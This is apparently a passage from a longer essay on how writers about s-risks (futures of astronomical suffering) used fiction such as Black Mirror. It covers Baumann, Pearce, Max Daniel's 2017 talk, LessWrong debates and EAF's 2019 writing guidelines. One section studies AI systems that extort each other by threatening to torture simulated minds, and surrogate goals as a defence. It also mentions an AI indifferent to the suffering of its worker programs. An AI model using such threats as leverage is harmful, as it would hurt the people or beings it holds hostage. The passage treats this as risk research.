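Baumann also deliberately kept every example in the typology short, because people treat an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is. He called his examples informed guesses and said that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. Others may be as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was for a medieval scholar.

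### Factory farms in the text and *Black Mirror* in the blurb

The main image in Baumann's introductory writing is of animals. *S-risks: An introduction* (Baumann, 2017) starts with the history of technology and spends more time on factory farming than on any future scenario. Few people want animals to suffer, but they want cheap meat, and indifference combined with industrial technology led to factory farming. Mind crime and suffering subroutines get about a sentence each, halfway through, and there is no fiction. Cutting those two sentences would hardly change the argument, because it rests on something that has already happened.

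Factory farming shows that people can tolerate suffering on a large scale when it is useful to them, but not that software can suffer or that suffering will be useful to whoever runs the software.

In the FAQ from the same year, Baumann gives mind crime as his first example of a possible s-risk, again without using fiction. The next question is whether all this is far-fetched. He answers that s-risks could happen in many unrelated ways, that the assumptions behind them are plausible, and that factory farming is a precedent.

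Fiction reappeared in *New book on s-risks*, Baumann's announcement of *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). The book's description opens with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Black Mirror* and the question of what would happen if worst-case scenarios could become reality. According to the description, the book focuses on s-risks that are realistic and avoidable. Only two of the eleven chapters cover what s-risks are and how they could come about. The others cover priorities, biases and remedies, such as moral advocacy and better politics.

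The opening fits the book's argument rather badly. According to Rozas's *Review of the book*, published in an academic journal in 2023, Baumann distinguishes s-risks from dystopias because a dystopia need not contain astronomical suffering. Orwell's Oceania is miserable, but it covers only part of one planet. A browsing reader can tell from the reference that the book is about terrible futures, but Baumann then has to explain why Oceania isn't an s-risk.

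Readers of the announcement mentioned more fiction. One praised "White Christmas" and *Surface Detail*, and liked that Banks had given the torturers a half-plausible religious motive. Another recommended a one-minute comic about sadistic robots that had given them a gut sense of how much s-risks matter. The same reader said that the most probable s-risks were instead incidental ones involving digital minds, and that an emotionally compelling comic about those would be very hard to make.

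Rozas objects to Baumann's definition of an s-risk and to the arithmetic, but not to the imagery. If every being in a vast future had a wonderful life apart from a few minutes of mild discomfort, the total discomfort could be astronomical, and Baumann would have to call that future a serious s-risk. Rozas also thinks Baumann's reasoning leads to fanaticism, in which a bad enough outcome takes priority over everything else, however unlikely it is.

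Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at no less than one in a thousand. Applied to 10^25 unhappy beings, that gives an expected 10^22, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. Even at a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number would be 10^13, over a thousand times the present population. The expected number is therefore very large even without Baumann's minimum, but the minimum matters to readers who would refuse to act on a one-in-a-trillion chance but might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

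### From tortured copies to threats between AI systems

The beginner's guide, dated September 2023, is the latest of these texts and has the least imagery. DiGiovanni cites no fiction. In his section on incidental s-risks, he mentions simulations of evolution and digital beings doing forced computation for an intergalactic civilisation. He draws comparisons with slavery, factory farming, dictators and existing AI. In one example, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. This was a harmless case of the almost-right AI that Sotala and Gloor feared.

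Without the forced computation, an argument with three premises would remain: people should try to influence the long-term future, preventing intense suffering should be among their top priorities, and the best way to do so is to prevent the worst cases. In an invented example of the last premise, a typical future contains 100 units of suffering, and there is a one per cent chance of a future with a million. Removing all the suffering from the typical future would prevent about 100 units, while halving the chance of the terrible one would prevent about 5,000 on average. If that chance were only one in 100,000, halving it would prevent 5 units on average, and working on the typical future would be better.

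So the probability matters a great deal. DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which is very different from the view that Sotala attributed to some of his colleagues in 2018.

DiGiovanni describes conflict between AI systems as a focus area of CLR. Two AIs that fail to reach a deal could create suffering as a tactic, even if neither wants it for its own sake. Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units of resources. One considers an equal split fair and insists on 50. The other considers it fair to divide them according to contribution and insists on 80. Their demands total 130, so if both have committed not to give way, they will fight, though almost any division would have been better for both. Different developers could easily build AIs with incompatible standards of fairness.

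An AI can extort another by threatening to torture simulated minds, but only if the other AI cares about suffering. Sotala and Gloor noticed this problem in 2017 when they suggested giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal failed. If the fallback were to reduce suffering, rival AIs would have a reason to create suffering as leverage.

One proposed remedy is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from anything that matters. For example, the AI might care as much about preventing a meaningless pattern of pixels as about preventing torture. An extortionist could then threaten to display the pixels instead, and nobody would be hurt if they carried out the threat. The difficulty is getting the AI to treat both threats alike, so that it doesn't give in more often than before or still invite the original threat.

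In this research, the simulated hell is a threat used in bargaining. The researchers study the incentives to make the threat and don't need to describe the hell itself. Much of their work would apply equally to threats to destroy cities or seize territory.

DiGiovanni explains CLR's move towards research on conflict between AIs by saying that few people work on it compared with alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. He also considers conflict research less likely to backfire. Success at alignment could give a cruel user a powerful tool, or produce an AI that is only almost right.

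Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019) comes closest to arguing that detailed scenarios hurt the credibility of people who describe them. It focuses on conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe because individual scenarios tend to be "highly speculative". The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a page of the same title that gives the same explanation. But Baumann's objection was that detailed scenarios are a poor guide to the future, not that they embarrass the people who describe them. CLR did consider outsiders' reactions when it left "suffering" out of its name in 2020, but that decision was about the name, not the scenarios.

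The timing doesn't show what caused the shift either. Hedonic Treader singled out torture as a threat in 2011, and Sotala and Gloor already recommended research on extortion in 2017. Concern for credibility may have encouraged the shift, but that is an inference, and the stated reasons are enough to explain it.

### David Pearce's objection

Except for those about animals and people, these scenarios depend on software being able to suffer. David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, doubts that it can. His doubt is hard to dismiss as indifference to suffering, since Sotala and Gloor quote him as saying that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz.

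Pearce makes the case in HedWeb's *Objections*, a page of replies on his website. He was answering Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, but his objection also applies to papers on s-risks. He says there is no evidence that simulated people would be conscious, and compares them to a simulated hurricane, which isn't wet. He adds that computers already beat people at chess without any sign of feeling, while some very stupid animals suffer horribly. He suggests that consciousness may depend on the special chemistry of carbon, or on quantum effects that hold a mind together as a single subject, in which case a program could copy everything a brain does without feeling anything.

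A believer in digital minds can answer that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated calculator really does add, although a simulated hurricane isn't wet. The hurricane example doesn't settle whether feeling is more like addition or more like wetness. Pearce accepts that his reasoning is not decisive, and his quantum hypothesis is a minority view.

Pearce's second objection doesn't depend on the first. Even if posthumans could simulate the past, he finds it inconceivable that they would. Running an "ancestor simulation", harmless as it sounds, would mean recreating Auschwitz, witch-burning and slavery, when they could use the same computers to run paradises. He expects greater intelligence to bring greater empathy, because failing to grasp what others feel is a failure of understanding.

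Sotala and Gloor disagree with Pearce on this point. They think humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a single all-powerful AI, which would gain nothing from caring about anybody else. Such an AI could know precisely how much its workers suffered and still not care. Pearce's second objection is most convincing for futures that humans or their descendants control, and is weak if an indifferent AI is in control.

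Defenders of s-risk work mostly answer doubts about artificial consciousness by appealing to uncertainty. Baumann says it is enough that we can't rule out suffering in artificial minds. He adds that several popular theories of consciousness, including integrated information theory, allow for artificial sentience. But integrated information theory gives him only partial support, because its leading proponents tie consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware. They accept that machines could be conscious but deny that software on an ordinary computer would be.

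DiGiovanni leaves the question of digital consciousness to others, but he makes a related argument from moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral view is correct. Moral views differ on what makes a future good, but severe suffering is bad on most of them, so a person who is unsure of their own values has a reason to prevent it. This argument helps answer how much suffering matters, but it can't show that a program suffers, because moral principles alone don't settle that.

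The appeal to uncertainty also has a drawback. Doubt about digital minds reduces the expected suffering in every digital scenario at once, so listing many scenarios does little to protect the case from that doubt. If the doubt is strong enough, the case depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number, which is the fanaticism Rozas complained about. But the same doubt applies to digital happiness. It reduces the expected value of the 10^54 years of emulated life Bostrom hoped for by the same factor, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer creating happy software to preventing unhappy software.

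Pearce endorsed *Avoiding the Worst* anyway, calling it one of the most important and disturbing books he had read. Someone who thinks that software feels nothing can still fear a dictator who rules for a million years, or the spread of wild animals, and their hunger and disease, to other planets.

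## Max Daniel's 2017 talk and its Black Mirror example

At Effective Altruism Global in Boston in 2017, Daniel explained s-risks to people new to the idea. He described them in one line, said he would illustrate them with a fictional story, and told Greta's story while showing screenshots. He mentioned only afterwards that it came from *Black Mirror*.

Daniel said Greta's story was virtually certain never to happen, because no future people imagine now is likely to happen exactly as imagined. It also wasn't an s-risk, since Greta is only one victim. He wanted the audience to accept only that many plausible futures are like her story in the ways that matter, or worse.

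After defining s-risks, Daniel returned to Greta and asked the audience to imagine her confinement multiplied by many orders of magnitude, for instance across a very large population of uploads. He used Matt, the technician, to explain how conflict can cause suffering. Towards the end, he said the story illustrates that artificial sentience is important and that an agent can cause severe suffering without evil intent.

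### How well Greta fits the two points

The episode depends on the copy being able to feel, so it fairly illustrates why artificial sentience matters. It is not evidence that software can feel, because the scriptwriters decided that it could. To support that possibility, Daniel instead argued that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle, and that researchers have drawn up a concrete roadmap for emulating brains.

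Daniel thought that malice made up only a tiny part of the danger, and that accidents and conflicts were more plausible causes. He was answering the objection that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that perhaps it could only come about if somebody aimed at it. He agreed that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering. But a paperclip maximiser, for example, might run worker programs that learn from something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

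Daniel used Matt, who only wants Greta to obey her owner, as an example of conflict. Similarly, agents competing for resources may do things that cause suffering even if they all dislike it.

This is a weak sense of "without evil intent", because Matt chooses the treatment to break her. An interrogator who tortures prisoners for information has no interest in pain for its own sake either, and most people would still call him evil. Daniel's real examples are factory farming and most wars. At least factory farming fits the phrase better, since a farmer gains nothing from a hen's misery itself. The accidents Daniel worried about look even less like the episode, because he feared that the first sentient programs might be unable to tell anyone they were suffering, whereas Greta can speak and objects immediately.

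The plot also depends on Greta being unwilling. An operator who can change how fast she experiences time might also be able to edit her so that she enjoys housework, or copy someone who already does. Jesper Östman had made a similar point about slaves and workaholics on Felicifia in 2011.

### As likely as extinction?

Daniel warned his audience against the tempting argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst risks, and that the best thing to do is therefore to prevent s-risks. The argument fails because "worst" here refers only to scope and severity, not to how likely the risks are or whether anyone can do anything about them.

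Daniel claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about AI already expected. He put the burden of proof on anyone who feared extinction from AI but not s-risks.

That moves too fast. Suppose an AI takes control and doesn't care about anybody. This may be enough for extinction, but an s-risk needs more. The AI's programs have to be able to feel, it has to find a use for their suffering, and it has to run them on an enormous scale. With invented chances of 50, 20 and 10 per cent for these conditions, each assuming the ones before it, the result is

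0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one s-risk for every hundred takeovers. With 80 per cent for each it would be about one in two. Both sets of figures assume the same technology, so the technology can't settle which is closer to the truth.

### Absurdity and the availability heuristic

Some people find the subject absurd, given that nobody has yet sent a human to Mars, and Daniel said this had been his own first reaction. He responded by pointing to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. There is no historical example of an s-risk, so people who trust their intuition will tend to underestimate the chance of one.

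The psychology only partly supports him. Tversky and Kahneman, who described the heuristic in 1973, wrote that people judge how likely a unique event is by trying to construct a story that leads to it. The event seems impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable story, and probable if they think of a particularly compelling one. For example, Tversky and Kahneman supposed that many readers must have felt an accidental nuclear war become more likely after seeing a vivid one in a film. They also suggested that a compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others with different outcomes.

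Greta's story could therefore correct an underestimate of how likely such a future is, but it could also lead people to overestimate it. Later experiments found the effect that Tversky and Kahneman had described from everyday experience. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election, which made them expect it more. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) reviews similar studies. In one, people who imagined being arrested believed more strongly afterward that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it, so the effect can extend to behavior.

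The same influence can affect how people judge rare events. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder defendant who claimed that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. They seemed to give this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

As the title of the chapter by Sherman and colleagues indicates, imagining something can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. This is a problem for a talk about s-risks, because Greta is easy to picture while a suffering subroutine is almost impossible to. An audience that tries to imagine both may overrate futures that resemble her story and underrate accidental suffering in simple programs. Nobody has tested this, so it is only a guess based on studies of other subjects.

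*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives some idea of how a talk can affect newcomers. It reports a survey of people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, and compares the answers 89 of them gave before and after. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20 per cent lowered it. Daniel's listeners were also mostly newcomers, but the Harvard audience heard arguments and a two-sided conversation, so the survey doesn't show how much effect a story would have alone.

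Attitudes may follow a similar pattern. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used generative AI to imagine a distant policy risk as a personal episode. Those who felt closer to the risk also differed more in their attitudes, and this link was stronger for satellites than for science funding, where opinions seemed more settled. Few people have a settled opinion on s-risks when they first hear a talk about them.

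Imagining a risk can help people judge it. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports on a 2021 study by Alyssa Sinclair and others, in which pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risk. The researchers had facts to use, but Daniel had no comparable figure for s-risks and could only compare them with extinction by AI, whose probability is also disputed.

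### Pascal's wager

The main thing Daniel wanted his listeners to remember about the probability of s-risks was that his argument was not Pascal's wager. In the version he described, hell is so bad that you should try to avoid it however unlikely you think it is. Daniel objected that the wager relies on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books and gives no reason to think that its hell is more likely than a competing one. He said that worries about s-risks draw on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, which a person can use to work out a very uncertain probability distribution over possible futures.

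This addresses the problem of competing hells but not fanaticism, Rozas's later complaint about Baumann. Answering that complaint requires a reasonably large probability, and Daniel said only that reasoning of this kind "could in principle" show that the probability isn't negligible.

In the LessWrong discussion of the talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than x-risks. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 10 per cent, an invented figure, the chance of an s-risk would be 0.1 per cent. That is the same as the minimum Baumann later gave, and people routinely insure themselves against risks of that size. Christiano's guess therefore counts against Daniel's claim that the two risks are similarly likely, but gives fair support to the claim that concern about s-risks isn't Pascal's wager.

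### Too weird to win support

Daniel said it was legitimate to worry that cosmic suffering and sentient software might be too strange a cause to attract money. But he said that ten years earlier, nearly everybody had ridiculed or dismissed the risks of superintelligent AI, or thought they were about *The Terminator*. By 2017, Bill Gates had endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about emulations, paperclip maximisers and mind crime. Daniel concluded that solid arguments can win significant support for a cause that seems weird.

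Good arguments can win support for a weird cause, as they did for AI risk, but one success doesn't tell us how many other weird causes had good arguments and failed to win support. How AI risk overcame its association with *The Terminator* also matters, because some of its advocates refused to discuss the films at all, while Daniel introduced his own strange cause with a television series.

### Two readers on LessWrong

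Kaj Sotala posted a link to the text of the talk on LessWrong, where it drew 106 comments. One reader complained that they had to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was, and had lost interest by then, mainly because "generalizing from fiction is not useful".

Tomasik pointed out that the first sentence under the title slide described s-risks, and asked whether that was insufficient. Daniel thanked the reader and added a paragraph at the top with a definition and a link to another article for people who already knew the concept. He kept the Greta example. The addition introduced a small inconsistency, because its definition follows the 2016 paper and differs from the one in the talk below it.

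Daniel's statement that s-risks are roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope caused a longer quarrel. Unlike the Black Mirror example, it relied on readers' concern for farm animals. One commenter considered factory farming an efficient way to produce food and thought the sentence made s-risk advocates look badly out of touch. Another compared it to the joke of listing jaywalking after arson and murder. Tomasik explained that "severe" meant how bad things are for each individual. Lukas Gloor added that many people who disagree with veganism still find factory farming terrible.

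The other reader, who used the name cousin_it, called the talk the most important thing he had read on the site in a long time. David Althaus asked whether he had missed the 2016 paper on the same subject or had found its explanation unclear, and cousin_it answered that he had seen similar articles before but this was the first to shake him.

The change he described was in his own reasoning, and he didn't say that Greta had shaken him. He said he had always assumed that s-risks were much less likely than extinction, which he still believed, and had wrongly concluded that he could ignore them. A third reader credited the talk's title and the catchy word "s-risk", and said that other articles had put people off with odd terms such as "computronium". The same reader noticed that you could read the summary, introduction and conclusion of the 2016 paper without learning that s-risks might be much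 worse than x-risks. Gloor replied that he and Althaus had deliberately kept the paper balanced, because they would put s-risks first only for people who care much more about suffering than happiness. He worried that the paper hadn't got the point across.

So the talk reached people whom a more cautious paper hadn't. It also had a bolder title, and neither of these admirers mentioned the story.

### Is an illustration fictional evidence?

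The complaint about fiction had a long history on the site. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the phrase in a 2003 talk. He developed the idea in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that when the subject of advanced AI came up, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

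Yudkowsky accepted that nobody mistakes these stories for fact. He objected that a story has to follow one possible future, while a forecast assigns probabilities to many. To show the difference, he wrote a scene in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent.

He also measured the evidence needed to support the details in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis. In his illustration, a future like *The Matrix* is a 100-bit proposition, and a person would need about 98 bits, enough to multiply the odds by about 3 × 10^29, just to pick it out as worth considering. Most of the work of forecasting is finding the right possibility among so many, and someone who starts by asking "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that work.

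Films also shape which questions people ask about AI. *The Matrix* makes people wonder who would win a war against robots, though a superintelligence might win before anyone noticed a war. A film can influence even people who don't believe it. Yudkowsky noticed that such people asked whether smart AI hadn't "led to" nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. He had written in his own draft that people defend their use of "the example", and he left the slip in to point out that *The Matrix* is not an example of anything.

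Most of this misses Daniel, who drew no conclusion about probability from the episode. His arguments would survive if he cut the story.

The objection about framing does apply to Daniel. A story about a prisoner and a jailer leads people to ask whether anyone would be so cruel, and he then had to explain that cruelty was mostly not what worried him. His disclaimer may not have helped much, since a listener can disbelieve the story and still think of it first when s-risks next come up. One newcomer on LessWrong asked whether s-risks were basically hellscapes. Another commenter replied that maximising human suffering would take a good model of human values, but producing an astronomical amount of it would only take huge numbers of people in bad conditions with no way out. The commenter suggested imagining an "immortal Pol Pot with space travel", which is much closer to Daniel's definition of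 an s-risk than Greta's story is.

Wei Dai's reply to Yudkowsky, *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), makes a better case for using fiction. It argues that stories provide little evidence but can provide insight, mainly by suggesting a hypothesis that a person has never considered and ought to take seriously. A perfect reasoner would not need this, because it would already have considered every hypothesis. By this standard, the episode was useful to anyone who had never realised that copying a mind might create somebody who could be mistreated.

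One commenter on Dai's post asked whether physicists' thought experiments also count as fiction. Another thought that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of the future, and that this was the difference between *The Terminator* and the paperclip maximiser. Both are made up, but the paperclip maximiser has no plot or hero and is used only to test an argument. Daniel used both a story and a thought experiment, and his paperclip maximiser is a far better example of accidental suffering than Matt is. A third commenter recalled finding *1984* an amazingly useful new perspective, but thought in retrospect that it had made them too paranoid.

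Althaus came closer to the fallacy than Daniel did. In the thread about the talk he argued, like Sotala and Gloor, that a good future is easier to spoil than to achieve. He added that it was no coincidence that even an untalented writer can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail. But as Daniel had said in the talk, how easily people can imagine a future is a poor guide to how likely it is. Writers need trouble for their plots. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an invasion of robots.

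### A million times worse

Daniel argued in the talk that s-risks are about as likely as extinction by AI. cousin_it thought them much less likely, but suggested that they could be more than a million times worse without being a million times less probable. Someone said this sounded like a recipe for Pascal's mugging, a version of Pascal's wager in which a stranger extracts money by talking about absurdly high stakes. cousin_it replied that one-in-a-million events aren't as rare as meeting God in person.

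He took from the talk, which was about preventing suffering, an argument for sometimes preferring extinction. He pictured the AIs that humans might build as a landscape. Most of it was a flat plain of AIs that simply kill everyone. A tall, thin peak represented an AI that shares human values, and around it lay a far deeper pit of AIs that are almost right. If the pit was more likely than the peak, he preferred the plain.

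Another commenter doubted that the pit was so close to the peak, since nobody worries about being served pure capsaicin instead of coffee. Somebody else suggested that a better comparison was between driving to the store and driving into its brick wall.

Christiano tested the million against two guesses of his own. One was that s-risks are about 100 times less likely. The other was that the available ways of preventing them are perhaps 10 times less effective:

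1,000,000 ÷ (100 × 10) = 1,000

On Christiano's figures, work on s-risks and work on x-risks are equally valuable when an s-risk is 1,000 times as bad as an x-risk. If an s-risk were a million times as bad, work on s-risks would be a thousand times as valuable. Christiano agreed that anyone who believed the million figure should mostly worry about s-risks.

But he didn't accept the figure of a million, because he thought it came from averaging the wrong thing. In an invented example, there is a 75 per cent chance that the same resources can make suffering a million times as intense as happiness, and a 25 per cent chance that they can make happiness just as intense as suffering. An s-risk is a loss of 1,000,000 units in both cases. With extinction, we lose the happy future we would have had, which is worth 1 unit in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second.

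Average of the ratios: 0.75 × 1,000,000 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 750,000

Ratio of the averages: 1,000,000 ÷ (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1,000,000) ≈ 4

Christiano said that only the ratio of the averages is relevant, since it takes into account how much there is to lose in each case. If happiness can be very intense, extinction destroys something of enormous value, so even a modest chance that it can be lowers the ratio. He thought there was a good chance, more than 25 per cent, that happiness could be produced as efficiently as suffering. If an s-risk is only four times as bad as extinction, his other two guesses would make work on s-risks about 250 times less valuable than work on x-risks.

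The result depends on which quantity stays fixed. *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on Tomasik's site Reducing Suffering, gives the example of Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian counts his happiness as +10 and his suffering as −1. A negative-leaning utilitarian thinks the suffering was ten times as important as the happiness. If you are undecided between them, you could keep happiness fixed and write the second view as +10 and −100, so Jim's life averages −40.5. You could also keep suffering fixed and write the same view as +0.1 and −1, which changes the average to +4.05 and reverses the verdict.

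According to Reducing Suffering, averaging works for doubts about facts but not for doubts about values, because rival moral views share no common scale. Christiano's reply is therefore strong on how much happiness a future computer could produce but weaker on how much that happiness would matter, which was partly what cousin_it was asking. He doubted that people would want to hand the universe to strange minds just because those minds took few resources to please. The essay recommends letting rival views bargain over resources, like factions in a parliament. A later post, *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, defends some comparisons between views by starting from what people experience directly. Its author had been very sceptical of such comparisons until about December 2023.

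Carl Shulman joined the thread to argue about the facts. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces two terms to an essay he wrote in March 2012: hedonium, resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and dolorium, the equivalent for pain. On LessWrong he agreed that with present technology it is easier to torture people than to make them equally happy. He explained that animals look for shortcuts to pleasure but not to pain, so evolution has had more need to guard against shortcuts to pleasure, for example by making food less enjoyable once an animal is full. An engineer with full control of a mind could remove these safeguards.

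Shulman also thought that people tend to compare pains and pleasures of different magnitudes. This is a problem for any argument that relies on images, because most readers can picture an extreme pain, such as burning at the stake, but not an equally intense pleasure.

Knutsson replied to the 2012 essay that hardware for producing pain might still be cheaper or easier to create than hardware for producing pleasure, even if both used the same energy to run. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions a more basic doubt. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so nothing better than contentment exists to weigh against the worst suffering. Christiano was wary of relying on intuitions here, since evolution gave people both their horror of intense pain and their strong wish to go on living.

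Christiano was also unconvinced by most of the scenarios in the talk. Among those that might lead to deliberately maximised suffering, only conflict made much sense to him, and he thought the best direct remedy was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion. He thought that almost all s-risks would arise because some civilisations hate suffering and so can be threatened with it. If he is right, using Greta to make people care about suffering could add to the danger. He still guessed that mature civilisations that hate suffering would reduce the danger overall, and said that he hadn't thought about it much.

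Daniel had ended his talk with an image of people sharing a car on a long journey. Some worried most about a hellish thunderstorm on the horizon and others hoped for a beautiful summer day, and he suggested that they compare maps. Christiano proposed more definite terms, under which everyone would spend a little time on s-risks and do whatever was easy, and suffering-focused altruists would do fewer things that tended towards destroying the world. Sotala replied that he supported the compromise and agreed not to destroy the world.

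## The 2019 guidelines on describing future suffering

Two years after that exchange, suffering reducers and other longtermists put a similar bargain in writing, with guidelines for each side's authors. In *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) advised people who write about the future from a suffering-focused point of view. Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges ran EAF, and their co-authors, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, had written the 2016 paper on s-risks. Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, wrote the companion guidelines for other longtermists. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, awarded EAF a million dollars the same year.

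One of EAF's four recommendations covers vivid descriptions of suffering. The others are mainly about extinction, which worried the authors more.

### A dangerous combination of beliefs

Vollmer and colleagues worried about readers who hold three beliefs together. The first is pessimism, the belief that the future will probably contain more bad than good if it stays on its present course. The second is that a person should always do whatever seems best by their own values, even against ordinary morality and the views of nearly everyone else. The third is that people should take their explicit beliefs literally and act on them in unconventional ways. Someone who holds all three might try to obstruct efforts to prevent extinction, or turn to violence.

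The 2019 guidelines say that combining pessimism, taking ideas seriously and acting alone in defiance of everyone else makes harm much more likely, though it doesn't always lead to harm. Acting alone was already discouraged, and the guidelines describe taking ideas seriously as a core part of effective altruism. They therefore ask writers to promote pessimism less, since writing about future suffering could easily spread it.

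Some invented numbers show what is at stake in that choice. Suppose 10,000 people read about s-risks. Of these, 20 per cent come away pessimistic, 1 per cent are willing to defy everyone else, and 10 per cent take their beliefs literally. If the three traits are unrelated, the number of people with all of them is

10,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 2

Halving the share of pessimists brings this number down to one, but so does halving the share of people willing to defy everyone else. Reducing pessimism has the greater downside, because pessimism about the future might be correct, and if it is, writers who keep quiet about it leave their readers worse informed.

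Vollmer and colleagues did try to limit that drawback. They told authors not to lie or distort their views, and to put honesty first when it conflicted with cooperation. They also wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, as a factual matter, that the future will be very positive, and base their case on strong moral assumptions or on how few people work on the problem. If so, there is little bad news to withhold. But, as with Tomasik's exchange rate, whether a future contains more bad than good also depends on values.

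### The four recommendations

Vollmer and colleagues advised authors to ask before publishing whether anyone could conclude that human extinction might be a good idea, including people who hear only a garbled version of the text. They advised reconsidering publication if that idea is central to the text. They generally recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks, without mentioning how the future could be bad overall, because plenty of theoretical articles already existed. Researchers could still circulate other material privately, as EAF had done.

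The second recommendation is for authors who want to discuss the fundamental questions anyway. They should go beyond academic norms and include some of the best arguments against their own position. The suggested reading included Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the importance of the far future and Shulman's 2012 essay on whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. The third recommendation is that authors should promote compromise between people with different values and consider acknowledging that preventing extinction is another way to improve the long-term future.

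The fourth recommendation is that writers should use graphic descriptions of actual or future suffering only where they are integral to the core message, and should then consider adding context and caveats. The same applies to vivid descriptions of dystopias. Vollmer and colleagues accepted that such passages may be important for showing how bad an experience can be. But they feared that graphic descriptions could lead readers to make rash, emotional decisions with harmful consequences, and could distort their view of how likely a particular outcome is.

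The worry about distortion is better supported, since it agrees with experiments in which imagining an event made people expect it more. Vollmer and colleagues give no example of a reader acting rashly after a vivid passage, and they don't argue that lurid writing makes its author look foolish. When they discuss reputation elsewhere in the document, they worry that people will associate suffering reducers with extinction and violence rather than with *Black Mirror*.

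Some of the earlier images would pass this test more easily than others. Tomasik could hardly explain his exchange rate without describing some extreme pain, but Daniel could have cut Greta from his talk, and Sotala and Gloor could have cut the treadmill from their paper. EAF wanted restraint in new writing, but in 2019 it was still recommending both the talk and the paper, and both are on the short reading list in Beckstead's guidelines.

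The rule on images is also the shortest of the four, and it is missing from the checklist at the end of the document. Under the closest item on that list, authors should picture their least sophisticated reader and consider whether that person could become more pessimistic than the author is. Tomasik last revised his milder essay in the month when EAF was circulating the guidelines, but he may have cut the gruesome parts years earlier.

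### The expected benefits of restraint

Vollmer and colleagues thought careful writing would build trust with the rest of effective altruism. They expected that trust to lead to regular research retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers. They expected mistrust to cut suffering reducers off from the most valuable networks and from work on AI alignment, and to make recruiting and fundraising much harder. In the worst case, they thought, suffering reducers would become what Tomasik called "a despised group", and any future work would be impossible.

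They also had reasons that didn't depend on EAF's interests. Common-sense morality forbids violence and sabotage, and an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, plausibly leaving more suffering than before. The guidelines separately ban advocating serious violence. In Beckstead's examples, the ban covers robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause but not stealing a laptop for the same cause, which is wrong but not violent. EAF knew of no actual case of wrongful aggression.

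In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reported that 21 researchers, from groups that included DeepMind and OpenAI, had attended its workshop near San Francisco in May 2019. Attendees rated the workshop about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. It is hard to tell how much the guidelines helped EAF reach these researchers, because it had been trying to build such ties for four years and had written the first version of the guidelines only two months before the workshop.

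### What Beckstead asked of other longtermists

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked authors to acknowledge that the future could go badly even if humanity survives, and might contain a great deal of suffering. Conflict between AI systems could cause this, for example, or a world government with bad principles. Under the guidelines, authors should also avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about extinction, and should point out any assumption that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average, or that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist.

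Beckstead asked writers to mention ideas for reducing astronomical harms where appropriate, and he put the request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. He recommended this only if they were comfortable doing so, had an audience open to unusual ideas, and followed EAF's guidelines. Those guidelines included the rule about vivid descriptions, so anyone who took up s-risks at his suggestion would be expected to follow it too.

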